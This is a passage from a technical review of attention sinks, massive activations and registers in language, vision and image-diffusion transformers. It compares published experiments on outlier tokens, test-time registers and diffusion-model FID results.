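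Peng and colleagues built a sink without large values more directly. At every layer, they reserved a few coordinates of the residual stream for the first position and set those coordinates to zero at every other position. The first token kept only the reserved coordinates, so every block could identify it immediately without a huge value to dominate the rest of its vector. Across three learning rates, the sink ratio rose from 33–68% to 71–76%, and this design suppressed outliers more than the other designs they tested.

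These models scored 54.6%, 55.4% and 55.9% on average across six benchmarks, against 52.3%, 53.4% and 54.0% for the baselines. Gated models, which had almost no sinks, scored within 0.1 points of the first group each time. Peng and colleagues conclude that models with more sinks perform better, but the results for their gated models contradict this, and the best of the three baselines had the fewest sinks. Models can apparently do equally well with many sinks or almost none, as long as heads have a convenient way to switch off.

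Li and colleagues suppressed sinks in a different way, and training converged faster. They kept softmax but normalized each head's output, so that the first token's unaveraged vector no longer stood out. They take the suppression of sinks as support for their account of how sinks form, but the do-nothing account predicts it too. Normalization scales even a tiny output up to full size, so a head can't switch itself off by attending to a sink, and learning one wouldn't help.

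In vision models too, a patch can receive high attention without having a high norm. Baxevanakis and colleagues found such patches in DINOv2-L, but their evidence is a set of example images, and they measured norms only at the output. If DINOv2-L had a late block that cancels large values, as language models do, a patch could have had a high norm earlier and lost it. The language-model ablations are stronger evidence because they test how changing the norm affects attention.

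### Residual sinks and the case for large values

Qiu, Huang and colleagues argue that large values matter for training. Their main evidence concerns residual sinks, which are coordinates with large values at nearly every token. In the language model Qwen3-235B, coordinate 1423 is a residual sink and also has a massive activation. Its value exceeds 1,000 at the first token and is unusually large at most others.

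On their account, a residual sink works as a volume control, shrinking the other coordinates during normalization. The learned scale that follows then almost deletes the large coordinate itself. In one model its scale was 0.004, while most others were close to 1. If the outlier accounts for a fraction r of the vector's length and its scale is ε times the largest scale $\lambda_{\max}$, the root-mean-square size of the normalized output is at most

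$$\lambda_{\max}\sqrt{(1-r^2)+\varepsilon^2r^2}$$

If ε is negligible and the largest scale is 1, the limit is 0.44 when r = 0.9 and 0.14 when r = 0.99. An attention sink works in much the same way in softmax, with its short value vector in place of the tiny scale.

Qiu, Huang and colleagues tested this by training models with 2 billion parameters on 120 billion tokens.

| Design | Largest activation | Final loss |
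|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Activations clipped at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| Activations clipped at 100 or 10 | – | training diverged |
| DynamicTanh | 73 | 2.216 |
| Gated attention | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Gated attention, clipped at 10 | 10 | 1.960 |
| Gated attention, learned scale before normalization | 640 | 1.954 |
| Gated attention, gate after normalization | 430 | 1.951 |

The clipping results are the best evidence that a standard model relies on its large values during training. But the gated model could still be trained with clipping at 10, and it ended with a slightly lower loss than the unclipped baseline. Most of the instability therefore comes from attention that has no other way to reduce its output. The changes in the last two rows give the network other ways to rescale its vectors, and both reduced the largest activation and the loss. In a model with about 24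 billion parameters that already had gated attention, adding the gate after normalization raised the average benchmark score from 52.7 to 54.8. These models appear to need some way to rescale, and a huge activation is one of several that work. Qiu, Huang and colleagues say they don't know why rescaling helps.

Peng and colleagues suggest another benefit of a large norm, that it keeps the sink's direction steady while the weights are changing. If training shifts a vector x by a small amount, only the part of the shift at right angles to x, written $\delta_\perp$, changes what later blocks receive:

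$$\mathrm{norm}(x+\delta)-\mathrm{norm}(x)\approx\frac{\delta_\perp}{r(x)}$$

where r(x) is the root-mean-square size of x. A vector ten times as long turns only a tenth as far for the same shift. This should protect the sink from changes in most blocks, but probably not from changes in the block that writes the spike, since a 1% change in that block's weights causes a shift in proportion to the spike. The model with reserved coordinates also kept a strong sink without large outliers, so steadiness doesn't strictly depend on them.

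The two groups disagree most sharply about DynamicTanh. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that it did not raise perplexity, while the loss reported by Qiu, Huang and colleagues corresponds to a perplexity about 29% higher than their baseline's. Much of this difference may come from the learning rate. The second group compared a baseline trained at 0.0043 with a DynamicTanh model that trained successfully only at 0.0005, so the gap reflects both the loss of normalization and much slower learning. The first group trained both models at 0.0003. Normalization, and the large values that work through it, may therefore matter mainly because they let a model learn quickly without becoming unstable.

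Adding normalization can also make outliers larger. *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals* (2026) finds stronger sinks and larger activations in a design that adds a second normalization across layers than in a standard transformer. This fits the view that large values have their effect through normalization.

Residual sinks don't depend on a low-information position, though. In gpt-oss, which has learned softmax denominators, Qiu, Huang and colleagues found neither attention sinks nor massive activations at the real tokens, but they still found residual sinks. A network can get the rescaling it needs from a few coordinates of every token, without repurposing any one token.

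## What happens when a network is given dedicated registers

Gates, learned keys and altered normalization change the parts of the network that might create a need for a repurposed position. Registers leave those parts unchanged and only add positions with no input content to overwrite. Darcet and colleagues trained three vision transformers, DeiT-III, OpenCLIP and DINOv2, with and without registers. In all three, the registers removed the high-norm patches from the output.

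### Where the outliers go

When DINOv2 was given four registers, every high-norm vector at the output was a register. The registers' norms also fell into a few distinct levels, unlike those of the outliers they replaced, and Darcet and colleagues do not explain why.

The information that a linear probe can find also moved from the outliers to the register. In a model without registers, a probe identified the type of aircraft 73.3% of the time from an outlier and 15.5% from a normal patch. In a model with one register, it scored 71.1% from the register and 14.5% from a normal patch. The register nearly matched the outliers it replaced, but it has no patch content to obscure a global signal, so its score is no better evidence of storage than theirs.

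Adding registers hardly changed the normal patches. A probe located 66.3% of them correctly in the model without registers and 65.8% in a model with four, and the pixel error was 15.9 without registers and 16.0 with them. If global information had been crowding out local content across the image, moving it into registers should have increased the local content in normal patches.

Darcet and colleagues also trained DINOv2-L with 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 registers. One register was enough to clear the visible artifacts from the attention maps. This may not hold for every model, since Bach and colleagues found that registers only partly removed the high-norm patches in DeiT-III Small.

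Registers differ in where they attend. In a DINOv2 model with four registers, one attended more to the borders of the image and the others more to the centre. All four attended to wide areas, as the class token does, whereas a typical patch attends mostly to its surroundings. Darcet and colleagues take this as a sign that registers hold global information. The wide attention suggests that registers collect information from much of the image, but it is not evidence that any other position uses that information.

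### Cleaner patches and better classification

The benefits differ a lot between models and tasks. Each cell gives the result without registers, then with them.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Segmentation (mIoU) | Depth error | Object discovery (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III | 84.7 / 84.7 | 38.9 / 39.1 | 0.511 / 0.512 | 11.7 / 27.1 |
| OpenCLIP | 78.2 / 78.1 | 26.6 / 26.7 | 0.702 / 0.661 | 38.8 / 37.1 |
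| DINOv2 | 84.3 / 84.8 | 46.6 / 47.9 | 0.378 / 0.366 | 35.3 / 55.4 |

Segmentation means labelling every pixel, and mIoU is the average overlap between the predicted and true regions. The normal patches are unchanged, so DINOv2's 1.3-point gain in mIoU probably comes from the few patches that the network no longer overwrites.

The last column is for LOST, the object-finding method whose failure prompted the original investigation. LOST links patches with similar features and starts from the patch with the fewest links, on the assumption that objects take up less of an image than background does. An outlier resembles few other patches, so LOST can easily start from one by mistake. This would explain how ruling out about 2% of the patches' vectors as starting points can raise the score by 20 points. OpenCLIP gains nothing because Darcet and colleagues ran LOST on the model's value vectors,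 where its outliers don't show up.

For segmentation and depth estimation, the first register brings most of the benefit and performance seems to peak at some number of registers, while ImageNet accuracy keeps rising as more are added. Darcet and colleagues settled on four, which add less than 2% to the computation, compared with about 6% for sixteen.

I think the most natural reading is that registers have two separate effects.

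Registers improve classification even in models that have no outliers to remove. Baxevanakis and colleagues compared the released DINOv2 models with and without registers, and found that ImageNet accuracy was higher with registers by 0.50 points in the small model, 0.38 in the base, 0.68 in the large and 0.39 in the giant. The small and base models have no outliers even without registers, yet they gained about as much as the other two. The differences are small, and each comparison is between separately trained models, but the version with registers scored higher in all four.

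### Register contents in classification

If registers store information about the image that isn't available elsewhere, giving their contents to a classifier should help. Baxevanakis and colleagues tested this by training linear classifiers on the outputs of three DINOv2 models with four registers each.

| Input to the classifier | Small (%) | Base (%) | Large (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class token and average patch | 82.28 | 85.07 | 86.62 |
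| Class token, average patch and registers | 82.12 | 84.92 | 86.74 |
| Average patch and registers | 81.60 | 83.44 | 86.58 |

Adding the registers lowered accuracy slightly in two models and raised it slightly in the third, which the researchers think could be chance.

Replacing the class token with the registers lowered the score by 1.63 points in the base model but only 0.04 in the large one. Either the large model's registers can replace its class token, or its average patch is nearly sufficient alone. A classifier trained on only the average patch would distinguish these possibilities. The experiment also uses only the final output, so it can't rule out that the class token got some of its information from the registers in earlier layers.

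### From register neurons to test-time registers

*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* starts from a finished model and moves its outliers into a token that had no part in training. The method relies on the few feed-forward neurons that create the outliers, which the researchers call register neurons. It has five steps:

1. Find the layer where the outliers appear. In OpenCLIP-B, patch norms jump after the feed-forward block of layer 6, and the class token's attention to single patches jumps immediately afterwards.
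2. Run a set of images through the model and mark every patch whose norm exceeds a threshold, such as 75 for OpenCLIP-B or 150 for DINOv2-L.
3. Average each neuron's activation over the marked patches, and keep the neurons with the highest averages. The researchers kept 10 in OpenCLIP-B, out of about 37,000, and 45 in DINOv2-L.
4. Add an extra token to the input, starting as a vector of zeros.
5. For each new image, copy each register neuron's highest activation into the extra token and set that neuron to zero everywhere else.

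The outliers then form in the extra token instead of the image. Doing the same with randomly chosen neurons didn't move the outliers, even when the researchers gave those neurons the register neurons' high activations. So where a neuron writes in the residual stream matters, not just how active it is. The register neurons that the researchers examined had unusually large output weights in the same few coordinates.

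In DINOv2-L, the researchers compared this test-time register with a released version of the model that had four trained registers.

| DINOv2-L | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Segmentation (mIoU) | Depth error | Object discovery (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No registers | 86.3 | 48.2 | 0.387 | 32.2 |
| Trained registers | 86.7 | 49.1 | 0.382 | 56.2 |
| Test-time register | 86.3 | 49.1 | 0.378 | 53.8 |

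The untrained token produced all of the segmentation gain and most of the object-discovery gain, but did not improve ImageNet classification. This fits the idea that registers have two effects, with the patches clearing once the outliers move elsewhere, but better classification seeming to require training the network with registers. The researchers warn that the 0.4-point difference on ImageNet could come from variation between training runs, but the similar gains at all four sizes in the replication make that less likely.

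OpenCLIP's performance changed little on any of these tasks. Adding a test-time register to the image encoder of LLaVA-Llama-3-8B, a model that answers questions about images, left the model's average score over eight benchmarks unchanged at 46.2.

Another method trains the registers along with a small share of the model's weights. *Vision Transformers with Self-Distilled Registers* makes two copies of a trained model and adds registers to one. The unmodified copy processes altered versions of each image to produce patch vectors without artifacts, and the copy with registers learns to match them. This also improved segmentation and depth prediction, so the original patches can be made useful again without retraining the whole network.

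### A simple model of a harmless outlier

The final version of *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* includes a simple mathematical model of register neurons. According to an unsigned online explainer of the paper, the first proposition is that if a register neuron and the direction in which it writes both lie in the null space of the prediction layer, meaning that this layer ignores them, the network can use them to create an attention sink without changing the prediction.

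The reasoning is easy to see in a stripped-down case. Let h be a patch's vector, u the direction in which the neuron writes, and W the matrix that makes the prediction. If Wu = 0, then for any number c

$$W(h+cu)=Wh$$

The network can therefore make c arbitrarily large. Suppose h = (3, 1, 0), u = (0, 0, 1), and W reads only the first two coordinates. With c = 500, h + cu is (3, 1, 500) and the prediction stays the same. But if the attention layer uses these vectors directly as keys, a query of (0, 0, 0.02) gives this patch a score of 10 and an ordinary patch a score of 0.

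If the network normalizes the vector before applying W, the outlier makes the first two coordinates about 158 times smaller. A large norm is then harmless only if the prediction doesn't depend on that patch, as when a classifier uses only the class token. This may be why outliers harm segmentation more than classification.

The proposition explains how a network can accommodate a sink, but not why it would form one. The explainer's reason is the do-nothing argument, in which softmax weights have to go somewhere. The model therefore combines a requirement of softmax with a kind of spare capacity, an unused direction in the vector. The proposition doesn't require the patch to be redundant or to store global information.

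### What it means that an untrained token works

A test-time register works because the trained weights already contain everything needed to turn a position into an outlier. The token's starting values make almost no difference. Initializing it with random numbers or the average patch instead of zeros changed a linear probe's ImageNet accuracy by at most 0.1 points. The mechanism therefore doesn't require a low-information position, and low information only means that little is lost when the position is overwritten.

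The result is weaker evidence about whether the network had enough storage. DINOv2-L classified no better with an extra position, but its weights had not been trained to use it, so a network that could have benefited from more storage would probably have shown the same result.

Adding more test-time registers changed little. The researchers spread the register neurons' activations over up to five tokens and measured what those tokens contributed to the others in the last attention layer. The contribution from five registers had a cosine similarity of 0.985 with the contribution from one.

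Trained registers are harder to replace. The researchers merged the four registers of the trained DINOv2-L into one by taking the largest-magnitude value for each coordinate. The merged token's contribution had a similarity of 0.834 with the original, and they conclude that the main role of trained registers may be to hold large activations. That conclusion seems slightly too strong, because at this similarity about 30% of the original contribution's squared length lies in other directions. The researchers acknowledge that the registers may also do something else.

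OpenCLIP-B did not need even the extra token for ImageNet, because the fixed key and value for each head, described earlier, worked in its place. The trained model needed something to attend to, but that did not have to be a position that could hold information about the image.

### Averaging out registers one at a time

*Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* tested how much a network depends on the registers it was trained with. The researchers took DINOv2-Small with four registers and replaced the registers' vectors with averages, one after another. Replacing one lowered the cosine similarity between the altered and original representations by only about 0.01, but replacing a second brought the total drop to about 0.50. They conclude that the registers form a shared buffer and that the network can spare one register but not two.

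Alternatively, the second register may have mattered more than the first. Darcet and colleagues reported that registers have distinct norm levels, which suggests that they aren't interchangeable, and one may account for most of the effect. Averaging out each register alone, and then every pair, would show whether the effect depends on the number of registers or on which ones.

The result also contrasts with that of Sun, Chen and colleagues, who fixed the values of all the registers in larger DINOv2 models and found that ImageNet accuracy fell by at most 0.1 points. The two studies changed different things and measured different outcomes, so both results could be right. It also matters whether the newer study averaged several registers together, which would blur the differences between them, or averaged one register over many images, which would preserve its typical norm and direction.

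The study mainly used sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rewrite a vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The researchers trained separate autoencoders on register vectors and high-norm patch vectors from layer 8, then set some features to zero and measured how much the model's representations changed.

| Features removed | Drop, five most active (%) | Drop, five least active (%) |
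|---|---|---|
| From registers | 48.17 | 47.05 |
| From high-norm patches | 0.31 | 0.28 |

The researchers infer that register features are about 150 times as important as those of high-norm patches. But removing the least active register features did almost as much damage as removing the most active ones, so the meaning of the features can't explain the drop. They attribute it to the same threshold as in the averaging experiment.

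The autoencoder may have caused the damage. According to the study's training summary, each token has only six active features. If the researchers chose both sets of removed features from those six, the sets share four features. If the least active features were already at zero, removing them changed nothing, and the damage came from replacing the registers with the autoencoder's imperfect copies, whose similarity to the originals was only about 0.63. Passing the registers through the autoencoder without removing any features would test this.

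A more basic problem with the comparison is that the high-norm patches were probably ordinary ones. The researchers selected the top 2.37% of patches by norm, the share of outliers that Darcet and colleagues had found in the giant model, but neither Darcet and colleagues nor Baxevanakis and colleagues found outliers in DINOv2-Small. The 0.31% drop may therefore show only that a network can tolerate changes to about one ordinary patch in 42. The study's other main claim, that outliers carry texture and background structure, has the same weakness. The researchers limit their findings to one layer of the small model.

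### Which results separate the two explanations

Both explanations are consistent with the outliers moving into registers, whether or not the registers are trained. They are also consistent with the better segmentation, which requires only that the outliers leave the patches.

The small DINOv2 models have no outliers without registers, but they classify slightly better with them, and the averaging experiment suggests that the small one comes to rely on its registers. If so, a network can use a dedicated position before it is large enough to overwrite its patches. This counts against the idea that repurposing starts because a network has parameters left over. It fits the combined view, in which the demand exists anyway and spare positions determine where the network meets it.

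The OpenCLIP experiment with fixed keys and values distinguishes storing information from parking attention, at least for ImageNet. It favours only the weakest form of the necessity explanation, because it shows what a trained model depends on but doesn't show that every such model must learn that dependence.

ImageNet accuracy in DINOv2 kept improving as registers were added, which gives some support to the idea that registers store information about the image. If they only absorbed unneeded attention, one should be enough, much as a single learned key was for the language models that Gu and colleagues trained. But the extra registers might just give the network more computation. Training DINOv2 with sixteen registers whose keys and values are the same for every image would help to distinguish these explanations, because such registers could absorb attention but could not store anything.

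## Image diffusion models, where every patch is graded

An image diffusion model has to output every patch, even plain sky. If networks repurpose patches only because some are dispensable, diffusion models should not repurpose any. If the architecture creates a need that repurposed patches serve, diffusion models should meet that need in another way or perform worse.

### A loss term for every patch

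Many recent pixel-based models follow *Back to Basics* (2025), which trains a plain vision transformer called JiT on raw image patches. Training mixes a clean image x with random noise ε:

$$z=t\,x+(1-t)\,\epsilon$$

At t = 0 the input is pure noise, and at t = 1 it is the finished image. The network receives z and predicts the clean image $\hat x$. Its loss is a sum over patches:

$$L=\frac{1}{(1-t)^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert\hat x_i-x_i\rVert^2$$

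A 256 × 256 image with 16-pixel patches has 256 of these terms, one for each patch and none for registers. If the network overwrites a patch and can't recover its content, that patch's term grows. The multiplier on each term is about 1.2 at t = 0.1 and 100 at t = 0.9, so the same error adds far more to the loss when the image is nearly finished.

The patch vectors also have little room to spare. Each patch contains 768 numbers, and the vectors in the base model have 768 coordinates. When *Back to Basics* made this model predict the noise instead of the image, its FID rose from 8.6 to 372. FID measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, so lower is better. The paper attributes the increase to the network lacking the capacity to carry that much unpredictable detail.

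The test isn't perfect. A clean patch of sky is easy to predict from the patches around it, so losing its content increases the model's error less than losing a bird's eye would. The training loss also doesn't directly constrain the middle layers.

### Large norms appear once there are registers

Starodubcev and colleagues trained JiT-style models of three sizes on ImageNet, with and without registers. Without registers, the patch norms were nearly uniform at every layer and size, and the attention maps had none of the bright background patches seen in DINOv2's maps. The same was true of diffusion models that work on compressed images or on DINOv2's features.

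Some of the added registers acquired very large norms, although there had been no outliers for them to absorb. The growth came mostly from the feed-forward blocks, as it does in language models. One of these blocks multiplied a register's norm by up to 499.

The registers also improved the images. The last column is for models with extra copies of the class label in place of the registers.

| Model | Epochs | FID, no registers | FID, registers | FID, class tokens |
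|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (131 million parameters) | 200 | 7.39 | 5.30 | 4.71 |
| Base | 600 | 4.80 | 3.80 | 3.71 |
| Large (459 million) | 200 | 4.13 | 3.17 | 2.95 |
| Large | 600 | 2.80 | 2.47 | 2.47 |
| Huge (953 million) | 200 | 3.52 | 2.69 | 2.38 |
| Huge | 600 | 2.35 | 2.02 | 1.90 |

The benefit of registers does not vary consistently with model size. At epoch 600, they lower FID by 21% in the base model, 12% in the large model and 14% in the huge model. At a resolution of 512 × 512, the huge model improves most, by 22%. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that only oversized networks use such positions, since the smallest model here uses them as readily as the largest.

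Training time matters more. Between epochs 200 and 600, the improvement fell from 2.09 to 1.00 in the base model and from 0.83 to 0.33 in the huge one. Registers therefore help partly by speeding up learning, and it is unclear how much of the gain would remain after much longer training.

Starodubcev and colleagues conclude that these models benefit from high-norm positions but have none available for that use without registers. The small DINOv2 models are similar. But the diffusion models still generate good images without registers, so high-norm positions are not strictly necessary.

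### Norm sinks and registers that carry information

Starodubcev and colleagues trained linear probes to identify an image's class from individual registers in the fifth of the base model's 12 blocks. Accuracy was about 0.9 for some registers, 0.4 for others and 0.02 for the worst. The registers with the largest norms had the lowest accuracy, so the researchers call them norm sinks and treat the others as carriers of global information.

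If this is right, the network stores global state and carries large norms at different positions. DINOv2's outlier patches had seemed to do both, since they had large norms and their features supported good classification.

The figure of 0.9 needs some caution. If the probe covered all 1,000 ImageNet classes, that accuracy would beat the 86.9% that the giant DINOv2 model achieves, in a far smaller network that receives a noisy image and has had registers for only a block or two. A likely reason is that the network also receives the class label, which sets the scale and shift of the normalized vectors in every block, including the registers' vectors. A register's vector can therefore reveal the class even if the register never attends to a patch. Unless the researchers withheld the label, the probe may have recovered the class from that input rather than from the image.

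The low accuracy of the norm sinks is also ambiguous, because a few huge coordinates can hide smaller ones that vary with the image, as they did in DINOv2's registers.

The registers' attention maps are better evidence that some of them gather information from the image. In a picture of a bird, some registers attended to the jungle behind it and others to the bird, its beak or the branch. The norm sinks showed no such pattern.

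Registers also lowered the norms of nearly all patches, which doesn't happen in DINOv2. When the image was very noisy, which is when the network settles its main layout, they made the vectors of neighbouring patches more alike. Starodubcev and colleagues suggest that without registers, patches have to carry global information along with their own detail, and that registers carry some of the global information instead.

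But the patches can evidently carry it. When the researchers generated images without a class label, models with and without registers produced much the same content, though the images from the model with registers had more coherent objects and cleaner details.

### Where the registers enter, and how many

The benefit depends heavily on where the registers enter the network. Starodubcev and colleagues varied this in the base model, whose blocks they number from 0 to 11.

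| Registers | Blocks with registers | FID at epoch 120 |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 11.1 |
| 4 | 4–11 | 8.37 |
| 16 | 4–11 | 6.80 |
| 32 | 4–11 | 6.45 |
| 32 | 4–9 | 6.65 |
| 4 | 0–11 | 10.4 |
| 16 | 0–11 | 11.3 |
| 32 | 0–11 | 11.9 |
| 32 | 0–4 | 12.3 |

These results count against the idea that registers help only by adding computation. Using 32 registers in all 12 blocks takes more computation than using them in only the last eight, but performs no better than using none. Adding four registers at block 4 increases the number of positions by less than 2%, yet gives almost 60% of the gain from adding 32.

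They are also hard to explain if registers only park unneeded attention. A register present from the start is available to every head in every block, so it should absorb that attention at least as well as one added later. Absorbing unneeded attention also shouldn't require 32 positions.

Starodubcev and colleagues think registers fail when they start in the early blocks because those blocks don't yet represent what the image contains, so the registers fill up with uninformative signals and pass them on. Their probe results fit this, since many early-starting registers had neither a large norm nor much information about the class. The explanation is still a hypothesis, and it doesn't explain why training doesn't lead the later blocks to overwrite a badly filled register.

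*Taming Outlier Tokens in Diffusion Transformers* reports a similar test on a 28-block model that generates the features of SigLIP2, a vision encoder trained on images and text. The model's FID was 5.89 without registers. Adding 36 registers lowered it to 5.54 when they entered at the first block, 5.33 at block 8, 5.49 at block 16 and 5.68 at block 24. Early registers therefore helped somewhat in this model, which is consistent with Starodubcev and colleagues' hypothesis because an encoder's features describe the content of the image from the start.

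The effect of the number of registers again counts against the computation account. When registers entered at block 8, four of them added 1.1% to the computation and lowered FID to 5.47, while a hundred added 29% and lowered it only to 5.58. A single register raised FID to 6.16. That seems odd if the network needs only one place for unneeded attention, although differences of this size could come from variation between training runs.

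### Class labels and prompt templates as registers

Some diffusion models had registers before anyone called them that. JiT inserts 32 copies of a class token into the later blocks to specify the image's class. In *Back to Basics*, this lowered the base model's FID from 6.69 to 5.49. Starodubcev and colleagues found that, as with registers, some of these copies act as norm sinks and others carry information beyond the class.

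The last two columns of their FID table show that, in the base model at epoch 600, plain registers lower FID by 1.00 and class tokens lower it by 1.09. Most of the gain therefore requires only the extra positions, not the label.

*Taming Outlier Tokens in Diffusion Transformers* found that the label matters much more in the huge version of JiT. Registers lowered FID from 30.34 to 23.14, and class tokens lowered it to 15.51. FIDs this high suggest a short training run without guidance, a standard technique that exaggerates the label's effect during image generation. The extra copies of the label probably matter more without guidance.

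Text-to-image models also take in text tokens, which the loss doesn't cover either. Starodubcev and colleagues examined several models that process text and image patches together. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, Qwen-Image and Z-Image, all the high-norm tokens were text tokens. FLUX also had some among its image patches, but these had smaller norms than the text outliers and disappeared in the later layers. PixArt-α, which keeps text out of the patch sequence, had a single patch outlier at block 16, which also disappeared.

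*Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines the role of chat-template tokens in Qwen-Image. The model's text encoder wraps each prompt in a chat template, which leaves five formatting tokens after the prompt. On a set of short prompts, 19% of the image patches' attention went to these five tokens and only 4.6% to the whole prompt. The formatting tokens contain little information about the prompt when they enter the image model. Replacing them with an average over 100 prompts left the typical image almost unchanged, with a median similarity of 0.99.

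Inside the image model, the patches take in the prompt in the first block, and the formatting tokens pick up the object's identity from the patches in the second. Later patches then get the identity from the formatting tokens. The researchers' interventions indicate that the network relies on this route to keep the object's identity.

This is some of the best evidence that a network uses a low-information position to store global state. The position is spare in the sense that no loss term depends on what it holds. However, some of the attention these tokens receive may not be useful. When Wu and Summa (2026) suppressed the strongest sinks in Stable Diffusion 3 in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, the model's images still matched their prompts.

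### The case for patch outliers

*Taming Outlier Tokens in Diffusion Transformers* disputes the claim that graded patches don't become outliers. Its main models generate the features of a pretrained encoder, and a separate decoder turns those features into pixels. In the model built on SigLIP2, a few patches had very high norms in the middle layers.

The two studies define outliers differently, but this doesn't explain the disagreement. *Taming Outlier Tokens in Diffusion Transformers* counts any token with more than twice the median norm, which could include ordinary patches. Starodubcev and colleagues compared the norms of all tokens without a fixed cutoff. But smallAI's *DSR*, a page that accompanies the released SigLIP2-based models, reports a largest patch norm of about 20 times the median in blocks 14 to 24, which any reasonable cutoff would count as an outlier.

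The choice of layer doesn't explain the different results either, because Starodubcev and colleagues also looked at the middle layers. Noise level may be a factor, since the outliers in the SigLIP2-based model weaken as noise increases, but the results differed even though both studies examined models at t = 0.5, halfway between noise and image.

The encoder is the most likely cause. SigLIP2 has severe outliers in its last few layers, and the generator has to reproduce features affected by them. Starodubcev and colleagues used DINOv2 features, which are much cleaner. *Taming Outlier Tokens in Diffusion Transformers* also found high-norm patches in a generator built on the base DINOv2 model without registers, but these patches diminished when the encoder had registers. If Starodubcev and colleagues used the version with registers, the two sets of results agree. The norm maps in *Taming Outlier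 Tokens in Diffusion Transformers* come from encoder-based models, so they don't contradict the finding of uniform norms in pixel space.

Some outliers remained in the generator after the researchers cleaned up SigLIP2's features with a test-time register, so the encoder isn't the whole cause. Patch outliers can therefore occur even with a loss on every patch, though the loss seems to confine them to the middle of the network, as in FLUX and PixArt-α.

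A temporary outlier need not destroy the patch's content. Suppose a block adds a large vector s to a patch's vector h, and a later block subtracts it:

$$h\;\rightarrow\;h+s\;\rightarrow\;h$$

The content survives, but if s makes the vector 20 times as long, normalization makes the original coordinates about 20 times smaller for every block in between. The patch would miss most of its processing over roughly ten blocks. This is a smaller loss than losing the content, and four of the 28 blocks remain to correct the patch.

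### Fixed positions and the effect of noise

The positions of these outliers fit poorly with the spare-capacity explanation. According to smallAI, they occur at the same places in the grid whatever the image, whereas DINOv2's outliers tend to follow the plain background. If the network were reusing redundant patches, the positions would change with the image. Fixed positions could still fit the explanation if they usually show background, as those near the edge might, so it would help to know whether they are less informative on average.

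The outliers are also weaker when there is more noise, which is the reverse of what one would expect. At t = 0.1, a patch is 90% noise and the penalty for an error is small, so discarding the patch's own content should do the least harm. The pattern makes sense if the outliers partly copy irregularities in the encoder's features, because noise hides those irregularities.

### Removing high-norm patches from the loss

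*Taming Outlier Tokens in Diffusion Transformers* also tested whether outliers harm training by producing a few extreme errors. The researchers excluded from the loss any patch whose clean encoder features had a norm above 100, which removed 0.1% of patches. FID rose slightly, from 5.89 to 6.06. They conclude that the extreme values are a symptom and that the real problem is the loss of local information in the encoder's features.

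The experiment is only a weak test of the argument about graded patches, although it does free some patches from the loss. It frees about one patch in every four images, and the network gets no signal indicating which one. The exempted patches are outliers in the encoder, not the ones that form inside the generator. The model must also still fill those places when it generates an image, which it has had less training to do. A better test would exempt the same few places in every image and check whether large norms concentrate there, as sinks did at the exempt tokens in Gu and colleagues' language models.

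### Whether registers hurt or help on encoder features

The studies also disagree about whether registers improve generators built on encoder features. Because training differed between studies, only the change in FID within each row can be compared across them.

| Study | What the model generates | FID, no registers | FID, registers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starodubcev and colleagues | DINOv2 features, base size | 6.58 | 7.48 |
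| Starodubcev and colleagues | DINOv2 features, large size | 3.91 | 4.44 |
| Starodubcev and colleagues | DINOv2 features, same network as for pixels | 9.40 | 10.12 |
| *Taming Outlier Tokens in Diffusion Transformers* | DINOv2 features, encoder with registers | 4.11 | 3.92 |
| *Taming Outlier Tokens in Diffusion Transformers* | SigLIP2 features | 5.89 | 5.33 |
| *Taming Outlier Tokens in Diffusion Transformers* | SigLIP2 features, cleaned by a test-time register | 4.63 | 4.58 |
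| Starodubcev and colleagues | Compressed images, base size | 10.40 | 9.40 |
| Starodubcev and colleagues | Compressed images, same network as for pixels | 7.20 | 7.17 |
| *Taming Outlier Tokens in Diffusion Transformers* | Compressed images | 16.05 | 14.47 |

For DINOv2 features, the evidence of harm is stronger. Starodubcev and colleagues found harm in three comparisons, with FID rising by 0.53 to 0.90. The opposing evidence is one improvement of 0.19 in *Taming Outlier Tokens in Diffusion Transformers*. That paper gives two FIDs for what appears to be the same model without registers in the generator, 4.11 in this comparison and 3.95 in another. Measured from 3.95, the improvement would be only 0.03.

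With SigLIP2 features, registers in the generator help mainly when the encoder's outliers are present. They lower FID by 0.56 with the original features but by only 0.05 with the cleaned ones, and in the second case the inception score, another measure of image quality, gets worse. Cleaning the features without adding registers lowers FID by 1.26. So the outliers that form within the generator do little harm by themselves, and registers may be compensating for a defect in the encoder.

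This also limits what the study can show about model size. It reports that FID fell from 28.03 to 23.93 for the small generator, from 20.36 to 9.81 for the base one and from 5.89 to 4.58 for the extra-large one. Each comparison changes the encoder and the generator together, and at the largest size nearly all the gain comes from the encoder.

Registers may be less useful on clean encoder features because global information is already available at every patch, as the probes of DINOv2 suggested. A pixel-based model has to build that information from noisy pixel patches. The number of values per patch can't explain the difference, since pixel patches and the base encoders' features both have 768.

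### Large values spread over all patches

Diffusion transformers can also have massive activations without outlier patches. Gan, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Unleashing Diffusion Transformers for Visual Correspondence by Modulating Massive Activations*, found that one coordinate in Stable Diffusion 3.5 averaged −44.5 over the patches, while the median size for all coordinates was 0.21. It was large at every patch and varied little from patch to patch. FLUX had two such coordinates.

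These large values raise the norms of all patches about equally, so a search for unusual patches misses them. A diffusion transformer may therefore get whatever benefit a large value brings without making any patch an outlier. The values resemble the residual sinks in language models. *Awakening Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found that their size depends largely on the current noise level and that the text prompt has almost no effect. *Massive Activations Are the Key to Local Detail Synthesis in Diffusion Transformers* links them to fine detail in the image.

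### Demand, computation or regularization

A large register norm is weak evidence that a model needs high-norm positions, although Starodubcev and colleagues' results are often compatible with such a need. Registers also developed large norms in the study's DINOv2-based generators, where they made the images worse. A register's norm may grow simply because no loss term restrains it. The improvement in FID is better evidence of a need, and it occurs mainly in pixel space. Registers there must be added after the early blocks, and more than one is useful, which suggests that the model needs somewhere to gather global information more than somewhere to put surplus attention.

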